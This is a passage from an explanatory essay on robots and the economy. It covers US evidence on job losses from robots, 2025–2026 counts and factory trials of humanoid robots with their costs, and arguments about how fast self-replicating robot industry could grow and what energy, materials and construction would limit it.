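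The results for workers were worse in the United States. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. MIT Sloan reports that they studied 722 zones and robot use in 19 industries. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If car-making adds 10 robots for every thousand of its workers, a town with a fifth of its workers in car-making has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, while a town with a fiftieth has 0.2.

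Employment and wages fell in the more exposed zones relative to the others. The two groups had not followed different trends before 1990, and the effect was separate from that of imports from China and Mexico. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. MIT News puts this at about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3 per cent of American employment.

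The national figures are less certain than the local ones, because comparing zones does not directly show gains they all share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between zones to estimate those gains. The two studies also measure different things. Robots could leave total hours in 17 countries almost unchanged and still do lasting harm to American towns that depended on car-making. In the town that builds extensions, robots of this kind would raise output but reduce the pay of the builders they replaced.

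### General-purpose robots in 2026

Factories worldwide were using 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

Humanoid robots are much rarer, and counts of them vary widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first count, of about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025. Bank of America's researchers put shipments that year at about 20,000. For the first half of 2026, An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* gives a research company's estimate of 19,100 worldwide, and Yu (2026)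 gives a figure above 22,000 in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. But Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Some of the difference may come from what each count includes, since the federation, for example, leaves out consumer and military robots.

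The number of robots shipped doesn't measure how many are working. The federation found that research institutions and companies collecting training data had bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Carmakers were testing a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant. Government purchases also account for much of the demand. cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer* reports that Chinese authorities spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related products in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier.

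The robots working in factories mostly repeat one task. The table combines figures from City News Service, Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Most of the figures come from the companies involved, which have an interest in good results.

| Robot and workplace | Task | Reported result |
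|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW plant in the United States | Loading sheet-metal parts | 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds |
| Kuavo, Chinese bearing factory | Loading and unloading parts | Over 98% success; 35–40 seconds a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker |
| Aitu, Chinese garment factories | Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success |
| G2, Chinese car-parts line | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker |

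A robot that handles a part every 40 seconds with a 98 per cent success rate would fail almost twice an hour. If making a garment took ten steps, each with a 97 per cent success rate, only 74 per cent of garments would come out without a mistake, which helps to explain why companies assign robots to single workstations. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the company's robots could not run a whole production process without people.

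The bearing factory's robots had also done little work. In a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. Judging by the number of parts, these are probably totals for all 15 robots. If so, one full-time employee would work as many hours in about six months.

The factory could have used fixed robot arms, which can do the task in as little as 10 seconds. But small manufacturers find it hard to adapt an arm each time they change products, and rebuilding a plant around arms can cost more than the arms. Humanoids are attractive mainly because they could work in buildings designed for people and move from job to job. So far they have shown little of that flexibility. At BMW, the robot did the same task for 11 months in an area that people had prepared for it.

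Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company EngineAI sells a basic one for $26,600. A study cited by volny.centrum.cz puts a complete system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000.

Even the cheap robot may not save money. If it lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, it would cost about $4.40 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it took 40 seconds to do a task that takes a person 15, replacing one hour of human work would cost almost $12, which is probably more than many Chinese factory workers earn an hour. Running the robot for two shifts a day would halve the cost, and matching human speed would reduce it much further.

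Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, but the industry has published little evidence that robots do so. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a new measure from the manufacturer AGIBOT that multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work unaided and by their efficiency relative to a benchmark. By this measure, 100 robots working eight hours each unaided at 40 per cent efficiency would count as 320 hours of useful work, not 800. This would be more informative than counting shipments, though a company could still choose an easy benchmark.

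### Robots that build robots

If robots become good enough to do all physical work, they could also make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. They expect growth to speed up in three stages.

At first, AI directs human workers. It might instruct each one through a headset, so that an untrained person could repair a machine and people who had lost office jobs could do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar argue that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. This seems optimistic. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile mills free advice from management consultants, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. A superhuman adviser could do better, but workers could still do only as much as their hands allowed, so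 superhumanly fast and skilful hands would be most valuable at this stage.

Robots then replace the human workers, including those who mine the ore, build the factories and assemble the robots. The number of human workers no longer limits production, because robots can build factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with roughly today's physical technology, this stock of machines could double about once a year.

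In the last stage, tiny machines build things by placing individual atoms or molecules, and might copy themselves in days or weeks. Part of the argument is that living things already do something similar, such as duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a couple of days. Duckweed shows that physics allows rapid copying, but it does not have to make computer chips, and nobody has built an artificial machine that copies itself from raw materials in this way.

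The doubling time depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make. If robots, mines and factories worth £100 million produce another £100 million worth in a year, after repairs, the stock doubles in a year. If they produce only £25 million worth, doubling takes about three years. In a podcast for Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder makes this calculation for a whole economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He works out how fast all the industries could expand together if labour were free, and arrives at a doubling time of roughly a year, even with heavy regulation.

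In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a factory can build a copy of itself without a new idea, whereas better software always needs one. Growth would accelerate further if practice made production faster. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first 18 doublings would then take just under five years, and the 19th would take less than a week.

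A shortage of energy would probably stop growth on Earth before then. Eighteen doublings would make the stock of machines about 260,000 times as large. If the machines began by using a tenth of the world's current energy, and their energy use grew in proportion, they would need about three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Greater efficiency would delay this limit, but the machines would have to become vastly more efficient to avoid it.

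Materials are a less absolute limit. Binder doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier, and iron and aluminium are plentiful in the Earth's crust, but extracting them quickly enough is difficult. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, mostly because of exploration, permits, finance and construction. Robots could shorten the construction, but a government might still take years to approve the mine.

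Construction time limits growth in the same way. A factory that needs six months to assemble a copy of itself cannot double in less time, however quickly it makes the parts. Binder suggests that a fast-growing economy would choose cheap, disposable buildings and equipment. This makes sense because if the stock of buildings and equipment doubled every year, a factory that wore out after five years would by then be a small part of the total. But it is hard to see how a factory for advanced computer chips could be disposable, since it needs extremely clean rooms and precise machines.

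The number of industrial robots is growing by 9 per cent a year, which doubles it about every eight years. At that rate there would be about 12 million in a decade, compared with about 5 billion if the number doubled every year. Manufacturers could already make more robots if customers wanted them, so the current rate does not show how fast production could grow. But annual doubling would require robots that can do nearly every job in the supply chain, and the humanoids of 2026 still need people to prepare their workstations and deal with their mistakes.
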